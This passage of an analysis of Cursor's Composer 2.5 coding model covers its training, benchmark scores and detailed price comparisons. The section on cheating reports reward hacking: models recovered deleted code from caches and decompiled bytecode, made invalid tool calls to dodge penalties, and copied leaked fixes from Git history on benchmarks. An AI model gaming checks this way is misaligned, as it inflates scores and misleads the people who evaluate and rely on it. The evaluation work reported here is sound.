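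Researchers call this *self-distillation*. In ordinary distillation, a weaker model learns from a stronger one. *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation* (2026) explains that in self-distillation the same model is both teacher and student, and only the context differs. The teacher can therefore do only what the model itself can do when given the right hint.

Published results on the method are mixed. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) tested a related version on programming-contest problems, using error messages and failed tests as feedback. This version matched the final accuracy of GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, with a quarter as many attempts, and it worked better in larger models. But *Surprisal-Guided Selection* (2026) found no benefit from the feedback in a small experiment on a 120-billion-parameter model, where self-distillation scored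 26.3% with feedback and 30.4% without it. *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (2026) also proves that moving a student toward a better teacher doesn't always improve the student.

Cursor's version may avoid some of these problems because it corrects selected turns and keeps the ordinary reward for the whole attempt. But Cursor hasn't published a comparison with and without the hints. It used the hints on coding style and communication, among other things, and benchmarks that only run tests don't measure these. The hints may therefore have improved the experience of using Composer 2.5 more than its public scores.

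### Deleted features as training tasks

Cursor trained Composer 2.5 on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2, and made some of them by feature deletion. Cursor gives an agent a working codebase with many tests and asks it to remove a feature without breaking the rest. The model in training then has to rebuild the feature, and the tests for it determine the reward.

In the online shop, the agent might delete the discount code feature but leave the basket and payment pages working. Rebuilding the feature is a bigger job than fixing a double discount, and Cursor can check the result without a human reviewer. The method can turn one codebase into many tasks, which is useful because Cursor used each task only once when training Composer 2.

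Cursor also selected and created harder tasks as training went on, because the model had begun to get most of its training problems right. If all eight attempts at a task pass, the average reward is 1 and every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from them except through the length penalty.

### How much the later training added

Cursor tested the base model and both Composer models on CursorBench 3.1, so the scores give a rough measure of how much Cursor's training improved the base model. Scores also rose on the two public tests. Moonshot reported the figures in brackets.

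| Test | Kimi K2.5 | Composer 2 | Composer 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench 3.1 | 31.9% | 52.2% | 63.2% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 47.3% (50.8%) | 61.7% | 69.3% |
| SWE-Bench Multilingual | 65.1% (73.0%) | 73.7% | 79.8% |

On CursorBench, Composer 2 scored 20.3 points higher than Kimi K2.5, and Composer 2.5 gained another 11. Without Cursor's training, the company would have had a cheap model that scored about half as much as Opus 4.7. But Moonshot was also improving its model, and Kimi K2.6 scored 47.6%, which is 15.7 points higher than K2.5 and about half the improvement that Composer 2.5 made.

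Cursor changed several things at once, so the scores don't show how much code pretraining, reinforcement learning, hints and extra tasks each contributed. They also don't show how much of the improvement is better programming and how much is familiarity with Cursor's harness, which Kimi K2.5 had not trained in. On SWE-Bench Multilingual, Composer 2.5 scored 14.7 points higher than Kimi K2.5 did when Cursor tested it, but only 6.8 points higher than the score Moonshot reported for Kimi. More than half of the 14.7-point gain could therefore come from removing a disadvantage that Kimi had in Cursor's set-up.

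Cursor's use of CursorBench during development may also have helped. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, says that when Cursor updated Composer 1.5 using real user sessions, it ran each new version on CursorBench and other tests to check that it hadn't got worse.

### Cheating in training and on tests

*Reward hacking* means passing a task's check without doing the work the check is meant to measure. Cursor disclosed two cases from Composer 2.5's training. In one, the model worked out the format of a cache (a file of saved results) left by a Python type checker and recovered a deleted function's signature (its name and inputs). In the other, it decompiled Java bytecode, the compiled form of a program, to reconstruct another company's programming interface.

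A human programmer who had lost some code might sensibly do the same, but in training the reward also strengthens the habit of looking for leftovers. Cursor caught both cases using AI agents that monitor the training.

Earlier Composer models had found other shortcuts. Jackson and colleagues report that Cursor used to discard attempts with invalid tool calls. The model learned to make an invalid call when it was likely to fail a task, which let it avoid the negative reward. It also learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits, since it couldn't be penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor changed the rewards to stop both behaviors.

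This kind of behavior can inflate test scores, and Cursor has published the best evidence that it did. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes how Cursor reran SWE-Bench Multilingual in a stricter harness that removed each project's Git history before the agent started and blocked the internet, except for approved sites that supply software packages.

| Model and effort level | Standard harness | Strict harness | Drop |
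|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7, max | 84.80% | 80.47% | 4.3 |
| Opus 4.7, xhigh | 83.74% | 78.60% | 5.1 |
| Opus 4.7, high | 81.42% | 77.75% | 3.7 |
| Opus 4.7, medium | 77.33% | 75.72% | 1.6 |
| Opus 4.7, low | 75.89% | 72.64% | 3.3 |
| GPT-5.5, xhigh | 77.80% | 74.40% | 3.4 |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.15% | 71.60% | 7.5 |

These results seriously weaken the claim that Composer 2.5 ties with Opus 4.7 on this test. At its default effort level, xhigh, Opus 4.7 leads by 4.6 points in the standard harness and 7 in the strict one. The 7-point lead is about two standard errors by the simple formula, and the 8.9-point lead at max effort is about two and a half. In the strict harness, Composer 2.5 scores below even Opus 4.7 at low effort and ranks last of the 18 configurations Jain lists.

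The table also shows that, at high effort and above, Opus 4.7 scored higher in Cursor's harness than the 80.5% Anthropic reported. The estimate that its score would fall to about 78% there, which was based on older Opus models, was therefore wrong.

Cheating may not explain all of Composer 2.5's drop. The strict harness also stops an agent from reading documentation online, which is a normal part of programming, and a model that often searches the web could lose more from this. Jain adds that the size of the drops depends on the prompt, and that telling a model to work without stopping led to more hacking attempts. But Cursor published results that hurt its own product, which makes them more believable.

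On SWE-Bench Pro, Composer 2.5 fell from 74.7% to 54.0%, the largest drop in the study. Jain shows one run in which the model found the later fix in the Git history and copied it. Leaked answers are therefore a more likely explanation for part of Composer 2.5's 35-point gain on Artificial Analysis's hard selection from SWE-Bench Pro, though Artificial Analysis may have used different copies of the tasks.

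Superconductor, an outside company that sells tools for working with coding agents, found the same behavior on private code. It builds tests from a customer's finished work. *Preventing agents from cheating on our custom SWE-Bench*, by Rajendhran, reports that 49 of the 339 solutions in the company's audit used the original answer, including seven from Composer 2.5. After Superconductor blocked access to the answers and reran the test, Composer 2.5 fell from 8th place to 16th. It was also one of two agents that still tried to fetch more history after finding it cut off.

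Cursor's training may have encouraged this. In a feature-deletion task, the answer once existed in the same codebase, as it did in the projects behind SWE-Bench. But other companies' models look for answers too. Jain's automated auditor classified 63% of Opus 4.8's successful SWE-Bench Pro solutions at max effort as retrieved rather than worked out. Opus 4.6's scores, by contrast, fell by less than a point on each test in the strict harness.

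The US standards agency NIST calls this use of leaked answers *solution contamination*. SWE-Bench has since removed later history from its official containers, but Cursor's copies were older than that fix. Superconductor's audit shows that a private test needs the same protection. Jain recommends CursorBench because its code isn't public, but doesn't say whether its containers leave out later history.

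### A model made for one harness

Cassano told Sequoia Capital that Cursor cared only about "software engineering inside Cursor and inside Cursor only." He compares a model to a storage drive with limited space. A smaller, cheaper model can hold more of what this job needs if it doesn't have to store material for other jobs. He concedes that the big AI companies also train heavily on code, so their models are partly specialized too.

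A more concrete benefit of training in the harness is that a model can learn how tools behave by using them, which helps when they are hard to describe fully in a prompt. A general model has to rely on the instructions it gets, but Cassano thinks Composer would know what to do in Cursor even without a prompt.

Outsiders can't run Composer 2.5 in a plain harness to test whether it does worse there. Superconductor ran it in the Grok Build terminal tool but doesn't report a separate score for those runs. Opus 4.7's strong results in Cursor's harness at least show that a model can do well in that harness without being made for it.

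Compared with Opus 4.7 at xhigh, Composer 2.5 is 1.6 points ahead on CursorBench but 4.6 to 7 points behind on SWE-Bench Multilingual. The harness can't explain this difference either, since Cursor ran both tests in its own harness. Some of the difference may be chance, but it suggests that Composer 2.5, like Composer 2, has an advantage on CursorBench that comes from the tasks or the grading. Cursor chose training tasks to match how people use its product, and it rewarded coding style, which CursorBench also considers.

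## Prices per million tokens

Cursor's advertised tenth of the price covers fresh input (text the model hasn't yet processed in the session) and output. It ignores cached input, which makes up most of what an agent sends. These were the list prices in May 2026, in dollars per million tokens:

| Option | Fresh input | Cached input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 2.5 Standard | $0.50 | $0.20 | $2.50 |
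| Composer 2.5 Fast (default) | $3.00 | $0.50 | $15.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $5.00 | $0.50 | $25.00 |
| GPT-5.5 | $5.00 | $0.50 | $30.00 |

The Opus 4.7 prices come from Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing* (2026), which took effect six days before Composer 2.5 came out. The GPT-5.5 prices come from OpenAI's *API Pricing*. Cursor's launch post left out the cached rates, but Cursor's current price list includes them, and *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reported the same rates soon after the launch.

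Opus 4.7 costs 10 times as much as Standard on fresh input and output, and 2.5 times as much on cached input. It costs about 1.7 times as much as Fast on fresh input and output, and the same on cached input. GPT-5.5 costs the same as Opus 4.7 except on output, where it costs 12 times as much as Standard and twice as much as Fast.

A gentic.news article about the launch, labeled as AI-generated, listed Opus 4.7's input price as $15 and said Composer 2.5 was 30 times cheaper. The correct price is $5, so Composer 2.5 is 10 times cheaper. The article may have used the price of Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, older models that cost $15 and were still on Anthropic's May price list.

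With Composer 2.5, Cursor doubled both the input and output prices of its default version, Fast, and left Standard unchanged. Composer 2's fast version had cost $1.50 for input and $7.50 for output, according to The Decoder's *Cursor takes on OpenAI and Anthropic with Composer 2*.

### One session at four prices

Suppose an agent rebuilds the online shop's discount feature in 16 steps. The first request contains 25,000 tokens of instructions, tool descriptions and code. Each later request repeats everything so far and adds 5,000 tokens: 1,000 that the model wrote in the previous step and 4,000 of file contents and command results. The last request is 100,000 tokens long.

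The 16 requests total 1 million input tokens, of which only 100,000 are new. If the cache works perfectly, the other 900,000 are billed at the cached rate. The model also writes 16,000 output tokens.

| Option | 100,000 fresh | 900,000 cached | 16,000 output | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 2.5 Standard | $0.05 | $0.18 | $0.04 | $0.27 |
| Composer 2.5 Fast | $0.30 | $0.45 | $0.24 | $0.99 |
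| Claude Opus 4.7 | $0.50 | $0.45 | $0.40 | $1.35 |
| GPT-5.5 | $0.50 | $0.45 | $0.48 | $1.43 |

Opus 4.7 costs 36% more than Fast here and five times as much as Standard, which is half the ratio of their advertised prices. Cached input makes up a third of the Opus 4.7 bill and two-thirds of the Standard bill.

The ratio depends on c, the share of the million input tokens that comes from the cache. With the same output, the bills in dollars are:

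Opus 4.7: 5(1 − c) + 0.5c + 0.40

Standard: 0.5(1 − c) + 0.2c + 0.04

Fast: 3(1 − c) + 0.5c + 0.24

| Cached share of input | Opus 4.7 | Standard | Fast | Opus 4.7 ÷ Standard | Opus 4.7 ÷ Fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $5.40 | $0.54 | $3.24 | 10.0 | 1.7 |
| 50% | $3.15 | $0.39 | $1.99 | 8.1 | 1.6 |
| 80% | $1.80 | $0.30 | $1.24 | 6.0 | 1.5 |
| 90% | $1.35 | $0.27 | $0.99 | 5.0 | 1.4 |
| 95% | $1.13 | $0.26 | $0.87 | 4.4 | 1.3 |

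Longer sessions have a higher cached share because the agent resends the earlier text at every step. If the job took 32 steps instead of 16, about 95% of the input would be cached. The job would cost $3.25 with Opus 4.7 and $0.79 with Composer 2.5 Standard, a ratio of 4.1. Composer's percentage discount is smallest in long sessions, although Cursor advertises it as "built for long-running agents". The saving in dollars would still grow, from $1.08 to $2.46.

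These estimates assume that both models use the same number of tokens, which they rarely do, so measured bills can differ a lot.

### Charges for storing text, and what a pause costs

Those totals leave out Anthropic's 25% surcharge for storing text in the cache for five minutes, which raises the Opus 4.7 rate to $6.25 per million tokens. The surcharge adds 12.5 cents for the 100,000 new tokens, bringing the Opus 4.7 bill to about $1.48, or 5.5 times the Standard bill and 1.5 times the Fast bill. Cursor lists no storage charge for Composer 2.5 or GPT-5.5.

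The five minutes start again each time the model reads the stored text, so an agent that never pauses for longer than that keeps its cache. A programmer who spends ten minutes reading the agent's code before replying will lose it. On Opus 4.7, the 100,000 tokens of history then cost 62.5 cents to store again, compared with 5 cents to read from the cache, so that one pause adds almost 40% to the bill.

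Customers can avoid this by paying $10 per million tokens for one-hour storage. In the example, this would add 37.5 cents to the session, less than the 57.5 cents that a single late pause costs. Anthropic calculates that the one-hour option pays for itself after two reads, and the five-minute option after one.

Losing the cache costs less on Composer 2.5. Processing the history again would cost 5 cents instead of 2 on Standard, and 30 cents instead of 5 on Fast. Cursor's price list doesn't give the cache's duration, so it's unclear how often this happens. With frequent pauses, Opus 4.7 costs closer to ten times as much as Standard again.

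### The same text in more tokens

At launch, Anthropic estimated that Opus 4.7's new *tokenizer* (the program that splits text into tokens) produces up to 1.35 times as many tokens as the old one. Anthropic now puts the increase at about 30% in its pricing documentation.

Outside measurements are similar or somewhat higher. The Decoder's *First token counts reveal Opus 4.7 costs significantly more than 4.6* reports that developer Abhishek Ray found an average of 1.325 times as many tokens as with Opus 4.6 for real Claude Code content and 1.47 times as many for technical documentation. It also cites 483 community submissions with an average increase of 37.4%. Willison ran Opus 4.7's system prompt (its standing instructions) through Anthropic's token counter and got 7,335 tokens, compared with 5,039 for Opus 4.6, or 1.46 times as many.

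Anthropic's upper limit of 1.35 is therefore too low for some documents, though its estimate of about 30% fits Ray's average for coding work. A customer moving from Opus 4.6 would pay roughly $6.50 for text that used to cost $5.

These counts compare two Anthropic models, so they don't show how many tokens Composer 2.5 would need for the same text. The Opus 4.7 bill in the example would stay at 5 times the Standard bill if Composer 2.5 needed as many tokens as Opus 4.7, but if it needed only as many as Opus 4.6, the Opus 4.7 bill would rise by about 30% for the same work, to 6.5 times the Standard bill. Running some code through both tokenizers would settle this, since Composer 2.5 presumably uses Kimi K2.5's public tokenizer.

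Using more tokens for the same text doesn't necessarily raise the bill, because a model can also take fewer steps or write less. Anthropic reported that Opus 4.7 used tokens more efficiently at every effort level on an internal coding test, even with the new tokenizer. Anthropic also warned that the model thinks more at higher effort levels, especially late in a session, and advised customers to measure their own usage.

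### Fast modes and bulk discounts

Cursor claimed at launch that Composer 2.5 Fast costs less than the fast tiers of other frontier models, and this was true of Opus 4.7. Anthropic's *Week 20 · May 11–15, 2026* (2026) describes a fast mode for Opus 4.7, added six days before Cursor's launch, that runs at about 2.5 times the normal speed and costs $30 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens. Composer 2.5 Fast cost a tenth as much for uncached input and output, and a sixth of Opus 4.7's $3 fast-mode rate for cached input. The example session would have cost $8.10 in Opus 4.7's fast mode before storage charges, about eight times the 99 cents for Composer 2.5 Fast.

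Someone who needed quick answers and was willing to pay Anthropic's premium could save almost as much as the advertised ratio suggests. But Opus 4.7 runs at normal speed unless the customer turns on fast mode, which in May was a research preview with a waitlist. Most people who kept both defaults were choosing between $1.48 and $0.99.

Anthropic halves the price of Opus 4.7 for batch processing, in which a customer submits many requests together and collects the answers later. Opus 4.7 then costs $2.50 for input and $12.50 for output, which makes it cheaper per token than Composer 2.5 Fast. Batch processing would suit a one-off review of several hundred files. It's a poor fit for a coding agent, which needs the answer to each request before it can send the next. For this reason, Anthropic doesn't offer the discount in its managed agent service.

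When a GPT-5.5 prompt exceeds 272,000 tokens, OpenAI doubles the input price and raises the output price by half for the whole session, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5*. Composer 2.5 accepts at most 200,000 tokens at once, so only prompts too long for Composer 2.5 trigger this surcharge. Anthropic charges no such premium for Opus 4.7, which accepts up to a million tokens.

### Subscriptions and places to buy

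Many programmers pay a monthly fee instead of a price per token. In June, both Cursor and Claude Code had individual plans from $20 to $200 a month, according to Amplifying's *Claude Code vs Cursor*. Anthropic limited usage in each five-hour window, while Cursor's plans included a certain amount of model use.

Cursor divided that allowance into two pools. A reply in the forum thread *Auto+Composer is there a difference in those plan* describes a "generous" pool for Composer and Cursor's automatic model choice, and a separate pool for other companies' models, worth $20 a month on the Pro plan. That $20 would pay for about 13 example sessions with Opus 4.7. The reply doesn't give a dollar value for the Composer pool, so we can't calculate how many sessions it would cover. Cursor also doubled the Composer 2.5 allowance during the model's first week, which made early users' costs look lower than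 they would be later.

Subscribers pay nothing extra for another session with either model while they stay within their allowance, so token prices matter to them mainly by affecting how soon it runs out. Token prices directly affect heavy users who exceed the allowance and companies that pay for all their usage.

Cursor's current plans favor its own models more strongly than its older plans do. New customers buy the X Subscription, which combines Cursor, Grok and the social network X. The cheapest paid plan costs $8 a month and includes the Standard version of Composer 2.5, but not the Fast version or Opus. From the $30 plan upward, customers can use Opus but pay the full list price from their first request, using prepaid credit. Cursor's *Usage and limits* confirms that customers on the older plans keep their two monthly pools.

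Teams pay a little more for Opus inside Cursor because Cursor adds its own charge per token to Anthropic's list price on eligible models. They can avoid that charge by using Opus in Claude Code.

Cursor doesn't offer a general API for Composer 2.5, so companies that want to put a model into their own software can't take advantage of its low prices. Anthropic and the three big cloud companies all sell Opus 4.7 at the same basic list price, and large customers can negotiate discounts. Only Cursor sells Composer 2.5, so customers can't bargain with a second seller.

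### Price changes since May

Both models still cost what they did in May. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 kept Opus 4.7's price, and the lower price of $4 and $20 came with Opus 5.5 on 22 September.

Anthropic made the bigger cut to the price of cached input, lowering it by 60% to $0.20 per million tokens. It explained that cache reads are "a large share of the cost of long-running agentic work". The new price matches Composer 2.5 Standard's cached rate and is less than half of Fast's.

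The table below recalculates the cost of the 16-step session, including Anthropic's charges for storing text. Grok 4.7 is the newest model that Cursor trained with SpaceX. Claude Haiku 5.5 is Anthropic's small model, released in October.

| Option in late 2026 | Fresh input | Cached input | Output | Example session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 2.5 Standard | $0.50 | $0.20 | $2.50 | $0.27 |
| Composer 2.5 Fast | $3.00 | $0.50 | $15.00 | $0.99 |
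| Claude Opus 4.7 | $5.00 | $0.50 | $25.00 | $1.48 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4.00 | $0.20 | $20.00 | $1.00 |
| Grok 4.7 | $2.00 | $0.50 | $6.00 | $0.75 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.10 | $0.01 | $0.50 | $0.03 |

At these token counts, Opus 5.5 costs almost the same as Composer 2.5 Fast, the default setting. In the 32-step version, Opus 5.5 would cost $2.16, compared with $2.57 for Fast. Opus 5.5 uses the newer tokenizer, so it may need more tokens for the same text, and a 30% increase would raise its 16-step cost to $1.30. In this example, Opus 5.5 costs 3.7 times as much as Composer 2.5 Standard, while Opus 4.7 costs 5.5 times as much.

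Standard is no longer especially cheap for a small model either. For prompts of up to 100,000 tokens, Haiku 5.5 costs a fifth as much as Standard for fresh input and output, and a twentieth as much for cached input. For longer prompts, Anthropic charges five times as much, so Haiku 5.5 costs the same as Standard for fresh input and output, and a quarter as much for cached input.

Fast modes have become cheaper too. Anthropic introduced one for Opus 4.8 at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, then removed Opus 4.7's on 24 July. Opus 5.5's fast mode costs $8 and $40, so Composer 2.5 Fast now costs three-eighths as much for fresh input and output, compared with a tenth in May. Cached input is now cheaper in Opus 5.5's fast mode, at $0.40 per million tokens compared with $0.50 for Composer 2.5 Fast, because Anthropic's cache discount also applies in fast mode.

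## Measured cost per task

Cursor and Artificial Analysis have both measured the average cost per task and found a bigger gap than the ten-to-one ratio in advertised prices. On CursorBench 3.1, Composer 2.5 cost $0.55 per task and Opus 4.7 cost $7.11 at its default effort level, 13 times as much. On the Coding Agent Index, Composer 2.5 Standard cost $0.07 and Opus 4.7 at max effort cost $4.10, 59 times as much. The $0.07 figure is almost certainly too low, because it seems to leave out the price of cached input.

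### Costs on CursorBench 3.1

Cursor calculated these costs by pricing each model's tokens at the list rate for their type, including Anthropic's charge for storing text, and averaging the totals across tasks.

| Model and effort level | Cost per task | Tokens per task | Steps per task | Cost compared with Composer 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 2.5 | $0.55 | 15,152 | 37 | 1 |
| Opus 4.7, max | $11.02 | 62,989 | 96 | 20 |
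| Opus 4.7, xhigh (default) | $7.11 | 43,942 | 72 | 13 |
| Opus 4.7, high | $5.01 | 32,227 | 59 | 9.1 |
| Opus 4.7, medium | $2.93 | 19,193 | 41 | 5.3 |
| Opus 4.7, low | $1.87 | 13,164 | 29 | 3.4 |
| GPT-5.5, xhigh | $4.37 | 17,905 | 46 | 7.9 |
| GPT-5.5, medium (default) | $2.22 | 9,065 | 35 | 4.0 |

Opus 4.7 costs almost six times as much per task at max effort as at low effort. At max effort, it scores 1.6 points higher than Composer 2.5 and costs 20 times as much. At low effort, it scores 15 points lower than Composer 2.5 and costs more than three times as much.

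GPT-5.5 at xhigh effort scored half a point below Opus 4.7 at max effort, but it cost 40% as much and used less than a third of the tokens.

Digital Applied (2026) summarized the launch as "$0.50 vs $7 per typical task" and put Composer 2.5's cost at about a tenth of Opus 4.7's. A tenth is the ratio of the list prices, but the quoted per-task costs give a ratio of one fourteenth.

### Cheaper tokens and fewer tokens

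Composer 2.5 costs less per task because its tokens are cheaper and it uses fewer of them. To separate the two effects, we first need to know which tokens the token column includes.

The token column seems to count only output, although Cursor doesn't label it that way. Composer 2.5's 15,152 tokens over 37 steps average about 410 per step, and the harness's instructions alone would take up more than that. The costs are also too high for the column to include all tokens. Opus 4.7's 43,942 tokens would cost only $1.10 even at the output rate of $25 per million, so the other $6.01 must come from tokens outside the column. Output accounts for 4 cents of Composer 2.5's 55-cent cost per task.

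Input therefore makes up 93% of Composer 2.5's bill and 85% of Opus 4.7's. Cursor doesn't publish the number of input tokens, but the share that comes from the cache allows an estimate. On SWE-rebench, 91.7% of tokens were cached for Composer 2 in Cursor and 92.3% for Opus 4.6 in Claude Code. If 92% of the input on CursorBench also came from the cache, the rates in Cursor's *Models & Pricing* give these average prices per million input tokens:

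Composer 2.5 Standard: 0.92 × $0.20 + 0.08 × $0.50 = $0.224

Opus 4.7: 0.92 × $0.50 + 0.08 × $6.25 = $0.96

At those prices, Composer 2.5 used about 2.3 million input tokens per task and Opus 4.7 at xhigh used about 6.3 million. Composer 2.5's tokens would have cost $2.57 at Opus 4.7's rates. Opus 4.7's higher prices therefore account for a factor of 4.7 in the cost difference, from $0.55 to $2.57, and its higher token use accounts for a factor of 2.8, from $2.57 to $7.11.

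Composer 2.5's cost advantage over Opus 4.7's default setting therefore comes more from cheaper tokens than from using fewer of them. At max effort, the price factor stays at 4.7 and the token factor rises to 4.3, so the two matter about equally. This split depends on the cached share. At xhigh, the factors would be 6.6 for price and 2.0 for tokens with 80% cached, and 4.1 and 3.2 with 95% cached.

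At its medium setting, Opus 4.7 took four more steps than Composer 2.5 and wrote 27% more tokens, so the two did similar amounts of work. Opus 4.7 cost 5.3 times as much, which is close to the estimated price factor and well below ten. This comparison checks the estimate without any assumption about the cache.

Some of Opus 4.7's extra tokens may come from its tokenizer rather than from doing more work. If its tokenizer produces 30% more tokens than Composer 2.5's for the same text, the token factor at xhigh falls from 2.8 to about 2.1.

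### Why one measurement is 7 cents and the other is 55

Artificial Analysis measured both of Composer 2.5's speeds. The medium-effort rows below come from Amplifying's company profile *Cursor* (2026), which copied figures from the Coding Agent Index on 9 June.

| Agent | Index score | Cost per task | Minutes per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 2.5 Standard in Cursor CLI | 62 | $0.07 | 9.3 |
| Composer 2.5 Fast in Cursor CLI | 62 | $0.44 | 6.7 |
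| Opus 4.7, medium, in Cursor CLI | 61 | $1.47 | 8 |
| GPT-5.5, medium, in Cursor CLI | 58 | $1.61 | 6 |
| Opus 4.7, max, in Claude Code | 66 | $4.10 | – |
| GPT-5.5, xhigh, in Codex | 65 | $4.82 | – |

Cursor is unlikely to have priced CursorBench at the Fast rate, which would have been one explanation for the difference between 7 and 55 cents. Composer 2 cost $0.56 per task on the same test, with similar numbers of tokens and steps. The two models have the same Standard price, but Composer 2.5's Fast price is double Composer 2's, so at Fast rates Composer 2.5 should have cost clearly more per task. At the Fast rate, 55 cents would also cover at most 17,000 input tokens per step, which is very little for work in a large codebase.

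The main problem with the other measurement seems to be cached input. According to Amplifying, Composer 2.5 Standard used 1.4 million tokens per task on the index. Cursor's lowest token rate is $0.20 per million, for cached input, so each task must cost at least 28 cents, four times the published figure. Fast used 1.6 million tokens per task, which would cost at least 80 cents at its cached rate of $0.50 per million, but Artificial Analysis reports 44 cents.

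The cost ratio between Fast and Standard suggests the same problem. Artificial Analysis found that Fast cost about six times as much per task as Standard and noted that this matches the difference in token prices. But Fast costs only 2.5 times as much for cached input, which makes up most of the input in an agent's session, so it should cost three or four times as much overall.

Both figures make sense if cached input cost nothing. If 92% of the 1.4 million tokens came from the cache, 112,000 would remain. Those would cost exactly 7 cents if 105,000 were fresh input and 7,000 were output. Cursor's launch post didn't give a cached price, so Artificial Analysis may not have had one to apply. It does seem to have counted the cost of Opus 4.7's cached input, since $1.47 is about what that model's 1.5 million tokens would cost with cached input included.

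The token counts could be too high instead. In August, Artificial Analysis changed how it counts some tokens, and in November it changed how it calculates costs. However, an overcount wouldn't explain why Fast cost six times as much as Standard.

Adding the cached input brings Standard to about $0.33 per task and Fast to about $1.18. SWE-rebench's results support this correction, since Composer 2 cost $0.25 per problem there for 1.08 million tokens, which scales to about $0.32 for 1.4 million.

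Artificial Analysis announced that Composer 2.5 cost about 10 to 60 times less than the two agents that beat it, and Cursor repeats that claim on its product page. The corrected costs, which include cached input, lower that range to about 3.5 to 15 times. Opus 4.7 at medium effort in Cursor CLI scored within two points of Composer 2.5. It costs 4.5 times as much as Composer 2.5 Standard and 25% more than Composer 2.5 Fast.

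The error also affects Amplifying's estimate that $20 of Cursor usage covers about 286 tasks a month, which assumes 7 cents per task. At 33 cents, $20 would cover about 60.

The remaining gap, between 33 and 55 cents, probably comes from differences in the tasks. By the estimates above, Composer 2.5 used 2.3 million input tokens per task on CursorBench and 1.4 million total tokens per task on the index, where answering questions about code made up a third of the score.

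Larger tasks didn't cost more for every model, though. Opus 4.7 at max effort cost 2.7 times as much on CursorBench as on the index, while GPT-5.5 at xhigh cost slightly less. Both models ran in their makers' harnesses on the index and in Cursor's harness on CursorBench, and the harness can greatly affect cost. On SWE-rebench, Opus 4.6 cost $1.12 per problem in the simple shared harness and $4.91 in Claude Code, where it also solved fewer problems.

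### Nebius's figure of eight times

Cursor's product page also quotes Badertdinov, the Nebius engineer who works on SWE-rebench, as saying that Cursor with Composer 2.5 is "around 8× cheaper than Claude Code and Codex". He doesn't give the dollar amounts or say which effort levels he means.

On SWE-rebench's tasks from early 2026, Cursor with Composer 2 cost $0.25 per task, Codex with GPT-5.4 cost $0.61 and Claude Code with Opus 4.6 cost $4.91. Claude Code was therefore about 20 times as expensive as Cursor, while Codex was only 2.4 times as expensive, so a single ratio would not describe both rivals accurately. Newer models and higher effort settings could have narrowed the gap between Codex and Claude Code by May.

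Eight is more believable than 60, even though Cursor chose the quote for its advertising. SWE-rebench reports cached tokens separately, and its figure for Composer 2 is consistent with Cursor's real prices. Eight is also within the corrected range from Artificial Analysis.

### The default speed

Cursor's figure of $0.55 per task appears to be for Composer 2.5 Standard, but customers get Fast unless they change the setting. If 92% of the input is cached, the same CursorBench tasks would cost about $1.83 each on Fast. Opus 4.7 at its default setting would cost about four times as much as Fast and 13 times as much as Standard. GPT-5.5 at its default setting, medium, would cost about 20% more than Fast.

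Fast averaged 6.7 minutes per task on the Coding Agent Index, compared with 9.3 for Standard. These times cover the whole task, including the commands and tests the agent runs. At the corrected costs, Fast saves 2.6 minutes per task for an extra 85 cents, or about $20 per hour saved. That is a good deal for an employer whose programmer would otherwise be waiting, but poor value for a job that runs overnight.

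Cursor also advertises Composer 2.5 as having "a fraction of the latency" of Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, but this depends on the effort setting. Artificial Analysis measured 5.8 minutes for Opus 4.7 at medium effort in Claude Code and 6.2 minutes for GPT-5.5 at medium effort in Cursor CLI, both quicker than Composer 2.5 Fast. Higher settings can take much longer. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* gives 17.7 minutes for Opus 4.8, Opus 4.7's successor, at max effort.

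### What a solved task costs

Dividing the cost per task by the pass rate gives the cost per solved task, which includes the money spent on failed attempts. On CursorBench 3.1, each solved task cost about $0.87 with Composer 2.5, $11.54 with Opus 4.7 at xhigh and $17.01 with Opus 4.7 at max. Because the models' scores are so close, the ratios between these costs are almost the same as the ratios between their costs per task.

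Over 1,000 tasks, Composer 2.5 would cost $550 and solve 632, while Opus 4.7 at max effort would cost $11,020 and solve 648. Opus 4.7 would therefore solve 16 more tasks for an extra $10,470, or about $650 per additional task solved.

The 1.6-point gap may be noise, so the estimate of $650 per additional success is very uncertain. If Opus 4.7's true lead were 5 points, the figure would be about $210. If the two models were equally good, the extra spending would produce no additional successes.

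A customer could also try Composer 2.5 first and send only its failures to Opus 4.7 at max effort. For 1,000 tasks, that would cost $550 plus 368 × $11.02, or about $4,600. This approach should solve at least as many tasks as using Opus 4.7 for everything, at less than half the cost. But someone has to identify the failures, which a benchmark does automatically and a programmer has to do by reading or testing the code. One user on Cursor's forum found that fixing Composer 2.5's work with Opus 4.8 doubled the coding time.

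### When a failure costs more than the saving

An employer pays for more than tokens. If an agent fails, a programmer has to notice the problem and repair it, and a bug that nobody notices can do further damage. Paying for Opus 4.7 makes sense when

(Opus 4.7's extra pass rate) × (cost of a failure) > (Opus 4.7's extra cost per task)

On CursorBench at max effort, a failure would have to cost more than $650 for Opus 4.7 to be the better choice under this formula. That is six and a half hours of a programmer's time at $100 an hour. A double discount that reached an online shop's customers for a weekend could easily cost that much, but a mislabeled button on an internal page wouldn't. At its default effort, Opus 4.7 is never the better choice under the formula, because Composer 2.5 scored higher on that test and cost less.

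The threshold is much lower on other tests. On the Coding Agent Index, Opus 4.7 at max effort led by 4 points and cost about $3.77 more per task than Composer 2.5 Standard, counting cached input. If each index point means one more task solved per hundred, Opus 4.7 is worth the extra money when a failure costs more than about $94, which is less than the cost of an hour of the programmer's time.

When Jain reran SWE-Bench Multilingual for Cursor and blocked access to leaked answers, Opus 4.7 at xhigh scored 7 points higher than Composer 2.5. Jain didn't report costs, but Vals AI measured $2.42 per task for Opus 4.7 on the similar SWE-bench Verified. With a 7-point lead at that price, Opus 4.7 would pay for itself once a failure cost $35, or about 20 minutes of work, even if Composer 2.5 were free.

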